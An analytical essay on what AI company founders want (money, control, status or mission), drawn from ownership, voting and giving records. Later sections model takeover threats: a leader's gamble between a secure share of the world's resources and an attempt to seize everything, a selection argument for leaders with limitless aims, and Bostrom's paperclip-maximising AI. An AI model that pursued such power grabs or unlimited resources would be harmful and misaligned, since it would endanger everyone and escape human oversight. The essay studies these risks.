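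| Founder | Share of the company | Control | Giving promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Sold to Google in 2014 | Depends on Google | No public pledge known |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | None as of October 2025 | Chief executive, with no votes of his own | At least half of his wealth |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | About 40% | About 85% of votes | At least half of his wealth |
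| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | About 1.4% | One of seven founders who share 50.1% of most votes | 80% of his shares |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | About 13% | About 61% of votes | 99% of his shares |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | About 84% in early 2025 | Majority owner | No public pledge known |

### DeepMind sold, Facebook kept

Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They planned to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. In January 2014 they sold the company to Google for a reported £400 million, about $650 million at the time. In 2015 Hassabis told Wired that he would rather look back on having helped to solve intelligence than on having built a multibillion-dollar business.

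Facebook had wanted to buy DeepMind too. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of the field, Facebook's offer would have made the founders richer, but Zuckerberg would not accept an independent board to oversee the technology's ethics. Google agreed to such a board and to a ban on military uses. If Metz is right, the founders accepted less money in exchange for these conditions. That is consistent with caring about a mission and is evidence against their wanting the largest possible fortune. It is also consistent with their wanting control, because the conditions limited what the new owner could do.

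The founders spent years trying to win back some independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had asked Google for a separate legal structure, partly because they didn't think a single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google refused. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and put Hassabis in charge of both. He had gained a huge research budget but given up any power to stop Google from replacing him. A founder who wanted above all to own and control his company probably wouldn't have accepted that exchange, but one who wanted to make the discovery or to be first might have.

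Zuckerberg had made the opposite choice with his own company. In 2006, when he was 22, he turned down Yahoo's $1 billion offer for Facebook, although his share would have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Peter Thiel, who was on the board, recalls Zuckerberg saying that he would only use the money to start another social network, and that he liked the one he already had. His refusal counts against the idea that he wanted only enough money to live well. It fits a wish for control, a love of the work, or a belief that Facebook would soon be worth far more. In his 2012 letter to investors, he wrote that Facebook had a social mission, to make the world more open and connected, and that it made money in order to build better services.

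In a later episode, the desire for control is easier to distinguish from the desire for money. In 2015 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. He would eventually have lost his voting majority by selling or donating so many shares, so in 2016 Facebook proposed issuing new non-voting shares that he could give away instead. Shareholders sued. The company dropped the plan in 2017, and Zuckerberg explained that the share price had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and still keep control for at least twenty years.

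When giving away shares threatened Zuckerberg's control of the company, he tried to change its share structure rather than accept losing control. If he keeps his promise to give away most of his wealth, that will be evidence against two explanations of his motives: that he loves wealth for its own sake, and that he wants to make his children as rich as possible. The voting control he protected when he was running a social network now also extends to Meta's work on AI. In 2025 he announced that the company would build "personal superintelligence" for everyone, and no group of outside shareholders can outvote him on it.

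### The 2017 dispute over OpenAI

Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Musk and Altman, who was running the startup investor Y Combinator at the time. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people were almost certain to develop advanced AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public as an exhibit in *Musk v. OpenAI*, which Musk later brought against his former partners. In December 2015 Musk, Altman and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that would try to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk gave it roughly $40 million over the next few years.

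By the summer of 2017, the founders believed they would need billions of dollars for computers, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted most of the shares, the post of chief executive and initial control of the board. His email from that September supports the claim about control: "I would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to perhaps twelve or sixteen directors.

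Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied for himself and another founder, Greg Brockman. He told Musk the negotiation had shown them that "absolute control is extremely important to you". They had founded OpenAI partly because they feared Hassabis could use artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) to become a dictator, and Sutskever thought it made no sense to give Musk the same opportunity. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and complained that Altman's reasons kept changing. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying with the nonprofit. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

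These emails are good evidence because their writers were bargaining over a real company and did not expect the public to read them. Musk's demands are consistent with a desire for control. He expected that control to shrink, which is evidence against his wanting to keep it forever, but nobody found out whether he would have given it up. The emails are also consistent with a sense of mission, since a person who believed AI could be catastrophic might trust only himself with it.

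All four motives appear in the account of the talks that OpenAI published in January 2026. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. He felt that he deserved a majority of the shares, and he wanted full control because he had suffered from not having it before. When they discussed who would succeed him, he surprised the others by mentioning that his children might control AGI. OpenAI published the account to discredit an opponent in court, so it deserves less trust than the emails.

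If the $80 billion figure is accurate, it is unusually helpful, because people with a mission rarely say how much money it requires. Musk's fortune passed $80 billion in 2020. *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week* (Tronco, 2026) cites a Forbes estimate of about $812 billion for November 21, 2026, ten times the sum Musk had named. The size of his fortune doesn't show that he has postponed the project, as Keynes's tailor kept postponing his payment. Most of Musk's wealth consists of shares in SpaceX and Tesla, and SpaceX is the company that is supposed to build the city on Mars, so he can spend money on the project through SpaceX without his personal fortune getting any smaller.

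Brockman's private diary, another exhibit, is rare evidence of how a founder thought about money. In 2017, while considering how to escape Musk's control, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wasn't writing for the public, and the question shows that a founder of a nonprofit with a grand mission also wanted to be very rich. But he named a finite sum, and the exhibits don't show whether a billion dollars would have been enough for him.

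### Altman without shares

OpenAI's nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary under its control in 2019, and Altman became chief executive. He took no shares. He told a Senate hearing in 2023 that his pay covered his health insurance and that he did the job because he loved it. In a 2024 interview he said he had taken no shares because most of the nonprofit's directors had to have no financial interest in the company, and because he already had enough money. Forbes estimated his fortune at $1 billion that year, mostly from investments in other startups.

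Altman's lack of shares in OpenAI is evidence that he wasn't running it for money, but weaker evidence than it seems. Some companies he had invested in, including Reddit, did business with OpenAI, so its success could make him richer indirectly. He also already had a billion dollars, so declining shares was a smaller sacrifice for him than it would have been for Brockman.

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He had no votes he could use to resist. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

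Altman could have built a new lab at Microsoft with enormous resources and, presumably, generous pay. HeLinks went back to a company in which he owned nothing, a choice that is easier to explain by a desire for control, status or a mission than by a desire for money. To return, he accepted the loss of his board seat, which he regained in March 2024, and an investigation of the events that had led to his removal.

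The episode also shows that founder control doesn't always depend on votes. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but his employees could make the company nearly worthless by leaving. Their reasons for wanting him back were financial as well as personal. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman could benefit from that incentive without owning any shares himself.

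During the same weekend, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger in which Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, would lead the combined company. According to press reports, he turned the job down. Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that the talks ended because Anthropic had raised practical obstacles. Amodei may have been refusing power, which would be rare for an AI leader, or he may have objected only to the terms.

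### OpenAI's restructuring and the verdict

In September 2024 several news organizations reported that OpenAI was considering giving Altman about 7% of the company. He told employees there was no plan for a giant stake. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit received about 26% of the new for-profit company and the right to choose its directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Altman received no stake, though 7% would have been worth $35 billion at the company's $500 billion valuation.

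No public record shows that the board formally offered him this stake, so he may not have refused $35 billion. Accepting it would also have been awkward while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were examining whether the restructuring was fair to the nonprofit, and Musk was accusing OpenAI's leaders in court of enriching themselves. Even someone who badly wanted shares might have waited until the scrutiny was over. If OpenAI later gave him a large stake without changing his duties or authority, that would count against the view that he cares only about control or the mission.

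In February 2025, Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. Altman dismissed the offer the same day, and the board rejected it. Altman owned no shares, so the refusal cost him no money, and it is consistent with any motive that depended on his staying in charge. Musk's bid is just as hard to interpret. He may have wanted to restore OpenAI's original purpose, as he said, to take control of a competitor to his own AI company, or to make the restructuring more expensive.

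In May 2026, a jury rejected Elon Musk's $150 billion claim against OpenAI and Sam Altman (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Before the trial, Musk had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. That counts against money as his reason for suing, though a rival with other aims could also give up an uncertain award. The verdict decided whether OpenAI and Altman were legally liable to Musk, so it doesn't establish what anyone wanted in 2017.

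Altman and his husband signed the Giving Pledge in May 2024 and wrote that they would support technology that helps create abundance. Little of their giving is public, so it cannot yet be compared with their pledge.

### A Chinese founder with no investors to please

Liang Wenfeng made his money with High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm, and used it to start DeepSeek in 2023. Chinese company records showed that he controlled about 84% of DeepSeek in early 2025, so nobody could have removed him as OpenAI's board removed Altman. He told the business outlet 36Kr that his goal was artificial general intelligence and that curiosity mattered more to him than profit.

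In the same interviews, Liang said DeepSeek had no venture capital because he thought investors wanted to cash out quickly, while his lab meant to concentrate on research. That explanation fits both a sense of mission and a wish for control. It is weak evidence that he turned money down, because investors had also been reluctant to fund a lab with no product. Investors were eager after DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, so refusing them then meant giving up money he could have raised. Press reports that spring described him as keeping them at a distance.

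DeepSeek also let anyone download its main models for free. A founder who wanted as much money as possible would usually charge for them, unless he hoped to weaken competitors who did. Liang told 36Kr that giving work away earns a company respect, so a founder who wanted standing among other researchers could choose this policy, as could one who wanted AI to advance faster. The free releases are therefore much stronger evidence against greed than against a desire for status.

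Liang may also have given money away anonymously. In 2022 a donor connected with High-Flyer gave 138 million yuan, about $20 million, to charity under the name "an ordinary little pig". Chinese media have suggested that the donor was Liang, but nobody has confirmed it. If he was, the anonymity would be good evidence that he wasn't giving for status.

### Musk's votes at Tesla

Musk says he made about $180 million when eBay bought PayPal in 2002. Over the following years he put $100 million into SpaceX, $70 million into Tesla and $10 million into a solar company, and then had to borrow money for rent. A person with logarithmic utility would never stake a whole fortune on ventures that might all fail, although Musk could still have found a well-paid job if they had. His choice counts against the idea that he wanted security or a safe inheritance for his children. It fits a sense of mission,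 since he founded SpaceX to help people settle Mars, but also a taste for great contests.

At Tesla, Musk can gain votes only by owning more of the company. In January 2024, when he owned about 13% of it, he wrote that he was uncomfortable making it a leader in AI and robots unless he had about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build such products elsewhere. He argued that 25% would give him influence but still let other shareholders overrule him. He said he would accept shares with extra votes instead, but had learned that Tesla could not create them after going public.

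The difference between these two ways of reaching 25% is enormous. If Tesla were worth $8.5 trillion, 25% of the votes would require shares worth $2.1 trillion under the present rules. With ten votes per share, he would need only 3.2% of the company:

10 × 0.032 / (10 × 0.032 + 0.968) ≈ 0.25

That stake would be worth about $275 billion. A man interested mainly in money would have had no reason to suggest the second arrangement, so his offer is some of the best evidence that he wanted the votes. However, he risked little by making it, because he already believed the arrangement was impossible.

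In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award to Elon Musk of up to 424 million shares, about 12% of the company. The award could be worth around $1 trillion, but to receive all of it Musk has to raise Tesla's value to $8.5 trillion and meet other goals, such as delivering a million robots. He cannot sell the shares for at least seven and a half years. Shortly before the vote, he told investors that he wasn't going to spend the money and wanted the shares for influence.

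Musk's threat to work elsewhere was believable because he had already founded xAI in 2023, with the stated aim of understanding the universe. He owned a much larger part of xAI than of Tesla, so the threat was useful in negotiating for more Tesla shares, whatever he wanted them for. The award gives him both votes and money, so his acceptance doesn't show which he valued more.

### SpaceX goes public

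Musk had more freedom to set the rules at SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. He had told employees in 2013 that he didn't want to list SpaceX before its Mars technology was secure, because shareholders might press for quick profits. He changed his mind in 2026, and the June offering raised $75 billion, a record that Anthropic broke in November, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026).

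The terms of SpaceX's offering addressed Musk's earlier worry. Under its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the offering, Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Class B shareholders also choose a majority of the board. Before the offering, Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares, 93.6% of the Class B shares and 85.1% of all votes, investingLive (2026) reports. *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026) quotes a rule that only a majority of Class B votes can remove him as a director, chief executive or chairman.

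These percentages imply that Musk could stay in charge of SpaceX with about 3% of the company, if any Class B shares he sells turn into ordinary Class A shares, as is usual. There must have been about 86 Class B shares for every 100 Class A shares. Other people held 6.4% of the Class B shares, or about 3% of the whole company. Musk would need to keep only slightly more Class B shares than they hold to choose most of the directors and prevent anyone from dismissing him.

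He owned roughly 5 billion shares, about 40% of the company, when it prepared to list. Wanting control explains the voting terms, but not why he keeps so many shares. He might keep them for tax reasons, because he hopes the price will rise, or because he wants even firmer control, since with 3% of the shares he could still lose votes on questions that all shareholders decide together.

Semafor contrasts Elon Musk's power at SpaceX with his earlier complaint about having too little say at Tesla. Musk is chief executive of both companies, so the comparison holds the person constant. He got more votes where he could do so without owning more of the company. That fits a strong wish for control, whether for its own sake or to protect a long-term mission.

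SpaceX tied some of Musk's pay to settling Mars. Fortune (2026) reports that he received a billion restricted Class B shares, which become fully his only if SpaceX reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and at least a million people live permanently on Mars. The shares could then be worth $600 billion or more. Another Fortune article (2026) reports that the award comes in 15 nearly equal parts, with different targets for the company's value, and that Musk could earn more shares if SpaceX puts giant data centers into space.

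The award tells us little about what Musk wants, even though it looks designed for a man with a mission. If he is determined to settle Mars, he would try without the reward. He could also accept it if he cared only about money, because he keeps his other shares whether or not a colony exists. He is 55 and may not live to see a million people on Mars. We would have learned more if he had turned the award down or agreed to lose existing shares if the colony failed.

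The award may also have strengthened his control on the day he received it. The voting percentages imply that he held almost half of the shares that carried votes, compared with the 40% he owned outright. His restricted shares would roughly account for the difference. If they do, he can vote the Mars shares before anyone lives on Mars.

The listing made Musk the first person worth $1 trillion, on paper. His fortune has crossed $1 trillion several times since, but by Tronco's figure it was $812 billion in late November, almost $200 billion below that level, as shares fell. He still had his Class B votes, and ordinary investors who lost money on SpaceX gained no more power to replace him. His control is now largely separate from the rise and fall of his wealth.

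### What Musk gives

Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012. In 2025 his foundation held about $16 billion and gave away nearly $400 million, or about 0.05% of his fortune. More than $310 million of the gifts went to another nonprofit he had founded, for a school in Texas. According to Tronco, Musk reported working for the foundation about an hour a week. Even if everything the foundation holds counted as already given, it would make up only about 2% of his gifts and remaining wealth combined.

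Musk can still keep the pledge through his will, but his record so far counts against philanthropy as a reason he accumulates wealth. The record fits a wish for control, because most of the money went to his own organization and another $20 million went to his donor-advised fund. It also fits his own explanation. According to Internazionale's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), a translation of an article from The Economist, Musk regards his companies as his great contribution to humanity, and he has said it is very hard to give money away in a way that does real good.

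If he believes this, we should expect him to give little away because of his mission. But the belief would also suit someone who simply wanted to keep his shares. One way to tell which motive is driving him would be to see what he did if SpaceX could reach Mars sooner by selling its AI business to a better-run rival, or by letting someone else lead it.

### Anthropic's founders

Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in January 2021 with their own ideas about how to develop AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). They set it up as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The founders' departure is consistent with both commitment to a mission and a wish for control,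 since at their own company they could decide how to pursue safety.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owns almost exactly as much of the company as each of the other co-founders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that, according to the company's filing, each founder has between 232 million and 244 million shares, or about 1.4% of Anthropic. Gerut (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that they are also paid under a policy of parity. An equal split is evidence against a strong wish to be richer than one's colleagues, but it would be stronger evidence if Amodei had once held a larger share and given up the excess after the company became valuable.

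Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. They closed at $97.17 on the first day and had fallen to $87.64 by November 23, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). At that price, Amodei's 240.6 million shares were worth about $21 billion, and the seven founders' shares were worth about $148 billion in total.

The founders have arranged to keep their voting power even if they part with most of these fortunes. Together they own about 10% of Anthropic, but a single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that each founder helps decide how to use those votes as long as they keep at least 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. Amodei could therefore part with all but around $400 million of his stake and keep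 his full say in those votes.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust also limits the founders' control. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it can appoint a majority of the company's board. People who wanted complete control would not have created it. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that they can overrule the trust if employees vote with them. On this reading, the trust constrains the founders mainly when their staff disagree with them, though only a serious conflict would show how much power it has.

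### The 80% promise

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and said that all seven founders had promised to give away 80% of their stakes. At the November 23 price, they would give about $118 billion. This is a larger share than the half promised under the Giving Pledge, but neither promise is binding. Canelakes quotes the company's filing, which describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give.

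If Amodei gave away 80% of his shares, he would still have about $4.2 billion, roughly twice as much as the median billionaire. The gift would not affect how he lives. If he valued wealth for its own sake, with logarithmic utility, he would lose as much utility as he would by falling from $4.2 billion to $840 million. Keeping the promise would be strong evidence that he neither values wealth for its own sake nor is saving it for heirs. It would not show whether he wants control, because the voting rules let him keep that anyway.

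A public promise to give away wealth can also bring benefits before anyone has given a dollar. It may make employees and regulators trust a company whose product could put many people out of work, and it gives the founders a reputation for generosity. A founder who wants status would value these benefits, but so would one who cares about a mission that depends on public trust. Giving quietly, or giving away votes along with shares, would be better evidence of a founder's motives.

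Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $400 million on November 23, a little over 2% of what he would have to give to keep his promise. He no longer owns the shares, but he still votes them under agreements with the funds. Zuckerberg had once hoped for a similar arrangement that would let him give away wealth without losing votes.

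Separately from the founders' promise, Anthropic itself committed 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, to a fund for public purposes (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The founders own about a tenth of the company, so they bear about a tenth of that cost, some $7 billion, and other shareholders bear the rest. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so no one at the company has to give up control of the money.

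Like other major shareholders, the founders agreed not to sell their shares for a while after the listing. The restriction ends around May 2027 for some of their shares and by November 2027 for the rest. They will then be able to give on a large scale, and whether they do will show if they meant the promise.

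## 2014 to 2026: does founder selection produce AI leaders with limitless aims?

A social network founder who never has enough shares is mostly a problem for the other shareholders. An AI founder like that could affect everyone, because machines far more intelligent than people might make the world many times richer, and whoever controls them might decide who gets the new wealth. If a modest share would satisfy the people in control, everyone else has less reason to worry about their aims.

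### What a tiny share could buy

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished satiable aims, which limited resources can satisfy, from other aims. He imagined an AI that controls 100 billion galaxies and cares mostly about making paperclips. After a chain of bargains with other AIs, only one hundred-millionth of its resources goes to people's interests, but that is still a thousand galaxies. Bostrom concluded that "a little motivation would go a long way", because some human values are satiable.

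Bostrom and colleagues later applied the idea to governments. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. If a country could give everybody a good life with 0.1% of its income, it would need to be only slightly generous. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It could arise if many people with different values shape the future, or if one extremely powerful person cares slightly about others.

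A founder who wanted to spend 99% of a vastly richer economy on settling other galaxies could still leave everyone on Earth better off than they are now, which weakens the case for worrying about limitless aims. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year. That is roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Forethought takes the low figure as weak evidence that much greater wealth won't make people much more generous. But in a vastly richer world, 6% would be ample if it went to people who needed it.

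Selfish wants may also become harder to satisfy. Money buys a billionaire little extra comfort today partly because a day has only 24 hours and a life about 80 years. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, mentions that resources could lose their appeal more slowly if they bought extra time. Forethought adds that someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. Either wish would give a person with no mission a reason to seek vast resources.

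### A sure share or a gamble on everything

Limitless aims could do more harm by making people gamble. Suppose the leader of an AI company can accept a secure 10% of the world's future resources or try to take everything, and will keep only 0.1% if the attempt fails. If p is the chance of success and u is the leader's utility from a given share, the gamble is worth taking when

p · u(1) + (1 − p) · u(0.001) > u(0.1)

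The table shows the chance of success at which the two sides are equal, calculated with the same utility formula as before. At r = 2, utility is −1 divided by the share.

| r | The two choices are equally good when | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | p + 0.001(1 − p) = 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | (1 − p) ln 0.001 = ln 0.1 | 67% |
| 2 | p + 1,000(1 − p) = 10 | 99% |

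A leader with logarithmic utility always wants more but, like the billionaire offered a coin toss, refuses the gamble at even odds. The most worrying leader values resources almost linearly, so that the last tenth of the world is worth about as much to them as the first.

Cautious leaders take more risk when losing leaves them with more. If failure left them with 1% instead of 0.1%, the chance of success they needed would fall from 67% to 50% at r = 1 and from 99% to 91% at r = 2. A promise to treat losers generously would protect people from the worst outcomes of a struggle over AI, but also make starting one less frightening. If failure left nothing at all, leaders with an r of 1 or 2 would refuse unless success were certain, while the linear leader would still need only a 10% chance.

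The calculation counts only what the leader gets. A leader who cared enough about the people a takeover attempt would hurt might refuse to try even at r = 0. Bostrom and colleagues think that most people's desire for power also diminishes fairly quickly. They suggest that most of us would rather be sure of power over our own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none.

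But caution about resources doesn't guarantee caution about AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose a woman expects to live 40 more years, but would live 1,000 if superintelligence went well and would die at once if it went badly. If she values every year equally, a 4% chance of success is enough. If she values n more years at ln(1 + n), so that each year adds less than the one before, she needs a 54% chance, which means she would still accept up to a 46% risk of immediate death.

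The numbers in this example are invented, but Bostrom's models also often favour accepting a high risk of catastrophe when extra years of life bring diminishing value. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, so he leaves out everyone whose birth a catastrophe would prevent. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His *Full speed ahead* (2026) says Bostrom had hinted at it in an October 2025 interview with Jonas von Essen. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles with AI than is rational for humanity as a whole. An AI leader with an ordinary wish to stay alive might therefore risk everyone's life.

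### Bargains over AI wealth

Rivals can agree on shares in advance instead of fighting over everything. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* suggests dividing the disputed resources according to each side's chance of winning an all-or-nothing fight. Suppose one side has a 60% chance and the other 40%, and the winner would take 99.9%. If both have logarithmic utility, fighting is worth the same as a guaranteed 6.3% to the stronger side and 1.6% to the weaker. Both would prefer any split that gives each side more than this, which leaves about 92% of the total to negotiate over.

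If both sides value resources linearly, fighting is worth about 60% of the total to one and 40% to the other. Those shares add up to everything, so a settlement only saves what the fight would have destroyed. The two sides can still gain from trade if they want different things. In one of Forethought's examples, a group with ordinary tastes takes the Milky Way and a group that wants as much happiness as possible takes all the other galaxies. But Forethought thinks such gains are unlikely when both sides value resources linearly and each has its own exact idea of how to use them.

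This is a reason to bargain early. People who are not yet rich still have wants that others can satisfy with few resources. Once those wants are met, Forethought warns, they may value each additional unit of resources as much as the last, and a fixed sum will no longer satisfy them. Bostrom and colleagues give another reason. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, anyone with diminishing marginal utility should welcome an agreement to share the gains, as a kind of insurance.

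Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a bargain that works even for people with linear aims. Suppose a million people each value a private project a thousand times as much as a shared project that they all like. If everyone funds the shared project, each person gets a million times as much of it as they could fund alone, and ends up a thousand times better off. Five AI leaders who made this deal would be worse off, because each would get only five times as much of something they valued a thousandth as much. With these numbers, the deal needs more than a thousand people, so it would be unavailable if a handful of leaders controlled the resources.

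### The selection argument

The argument that AI companies end up with dangerous leaders because of how founders succeed has four premises:

1. Some people have limitless aims before they are rich, and others do not.
2. Limitless aims make a person more likely to found a company, raise money for it and stay in charge.
3. The leaders of frontier AI companies passed through these filters, which are especially strong in their industry.
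4. Leaders' aims steer what their companies do.

If all four are true, people with limitless aims are much more common among those who steer AI companies than in the population. The table illustrates this with invented figures. It starts with 100,000 people, 5% of whom have limitless aims, and assumes that each filter lets through 10% of the people without such aims.

| Stage | Share of people with limitless aims who pass | With limitless aims | Others | Share with limitless aims |
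|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |
| Found a company | 30% | 1,500 | 9,500 | 14% |
| Raise money | 20% | 300 | 950 | 24% |
| Stay in charge | 30% | 90 | 95 | 49% |

The filters favour people with limitless aims by factors of three, two and three, which multiply to 18. If each filter favoured them by a factor of only 1.5, the factors would multiply to about 3.4, and people with limitless aims would make up 15% of the final group. Small errors in each factor make a large difference to the result.

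Multiplying the factors is also wrong if the filters overlap. Suppose each filter selects for boldness, and 60% of people with limitless aims are bold, compared with 15% of the others. At the start, 3,000 people with limitless aims and 14,250 others are bold. Even if the filters removed everyone who wasn't bold, only 17% of those left would have limitless aims. Adding more filters of this kind wouldn't raise the figure, because everyone left would already be bold. A researcher who measured each filter separately in the general population might find a large advantage each time and wrongly multiply the advantages together.

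Even a small share of leaders with limitless aims could matter, because one reckless leader might be enough to cause a disaster. If six people lead frontier AI companies and each has an independent 15% chance of having limitless aims, the chance that at least one does is 62%. Without any selection effect, at 5% each, it would be 26%. On these assumptions, limiting what any one leader can do would be the most effective protection, since choosing leaders more carefully would lower the risk but not remove it.

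### Drive is different from wanting without limit

The survey by Bain and colleagues provides reasonable support for the premise that people differ in how much they want. In every country, a minority wanted the largest prize on offer. But the prizes were imaginary, so the answers don't show how many people would give up something valuable to keep getting richer.

The evidence that limitless aims help founders is much weaker, because the studies of founders' drive, optimism and risk tolerance didn't measure whether their wants had a limit. Drive and risk tolerance would help someone found a company, but people can have these traits and still have a goal they can reach. A surgeon may work 80 hours a week until she can perform a difficult operation safely, and a man may bet his house to pay off a debt.

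Limitless aims might also hurt a founder's chances. Someone who turns down every offer may end up with a worthless company, and someone who demands complete control may never raise enough money. If founders with limitless aims were half as likely as others to stay in charge, their final share in the illustration would fall from 49% to about 14%. The factors of three, two and three are guesses, and the real values could be close to one.

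Even without any selection, wealth could also make leaders' aims look limitless, because it satisfies their limited wants first and leaves the limitless ones. Forethought points out that the remaining wants may be selfish. It also describes a slower selection that continues after people become rich. People who care as much about the distant future as the present save more, so they gradually own a larger share of the world's wealth. But this could take too long to matter if people make the most important decisions about AI soon.

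### Missions that always need more money

A mission can be finite, since someone who wants to eradicate a disease needs no more money for it once the disease is gone. When the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025) remarked that Altman seemed "incredibly ambitious", he answered that building artificial general intelligence and making it a force for good would be one of the most exciting and positive things anybody could ever do. In principle he could finish that task, though he might also want to be the one who finishes it, as Schumpeter's entrepreneur would.

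For other missions, the value of money grows almost linearly, because ten times as much money can help nearly ten times as many people. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he was getting rich to give the money away, reasoned this way. In a 2022 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, he argued that someone earning for charity should take much larger risks than someone earning for himself.

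In 2020 Bankman-Fried illustrated his attitude to risk on Twitter with a bet that wins 10% of the time and pays 10,000 times the stake. A person with $100,000 and logarithmic utility should stake about $10,000. Bankman-Fried wrote that he would probably stake about $50,000, which is bolder, but someone with linear utility would have staked the whole $100,000.

Bankman-Fried went further in 2022, when the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would accept a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying everything. He said he would if the doubled world was really worth twice as much, and that he would keep playing. Each round raises the average outcome by 2%, so after ten rounds the average is 22% higher than at the start. But the chance that anything still exists is 0.51^10, or about one in 840. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, later testified that he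 had told her he would accept a similar coin toss.

FTX collapsed in November 2022 after billions of dollars of customers' money went missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Venture capitalists had put nearly $2 billion into FTX, so his case shows that investors will back someone who talks about money this way, but it doesn't show how common such people are among founders. Many donors accept that good causes, too, run out of cheap opportunities.

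The case also shows why such people may be rare among all founders but common among the most successful. If 1,000 people each bet everything they have on ten double-or-nothing tosses in a row, with a 51% chance of winning each toss, only about one will have any money left, but that person will have 1,024 times as much as they started with. A list of the richest people would include this winner and none of the 999 who lost. An equally talented but cautious person would have no chance of getting onto the list so quickly.

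Reasoning like Bankman-Fried's could also apply to AI. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* warns about utilitarianism at AI companies, the view that we should produce as much wellbeing as possible. If AIs could experience more pleasure per watt than people, a strict utilitarian would give them all the world's resources, even if people had to go without. Such a person would gain nothing personally and could still be more dangerous than someone who wanted a huge personal fortune. But only an unusually strict utilitarian would accept this conclusion, and a leader who gave any independent weight to human lives would have a reason to stop well before giving AIs everything.

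### The most optimistic person builds

Selection can produce a dangerous leader even among people with modest aims and good intentions. In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone. If they judge independently whether it would do good, the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to act.

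Suppose building a certain AI system would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Ten well-meaning people each estimate its value, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the system would do good. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake and builds it is

1 − 0.84^10 ≈ 0.82

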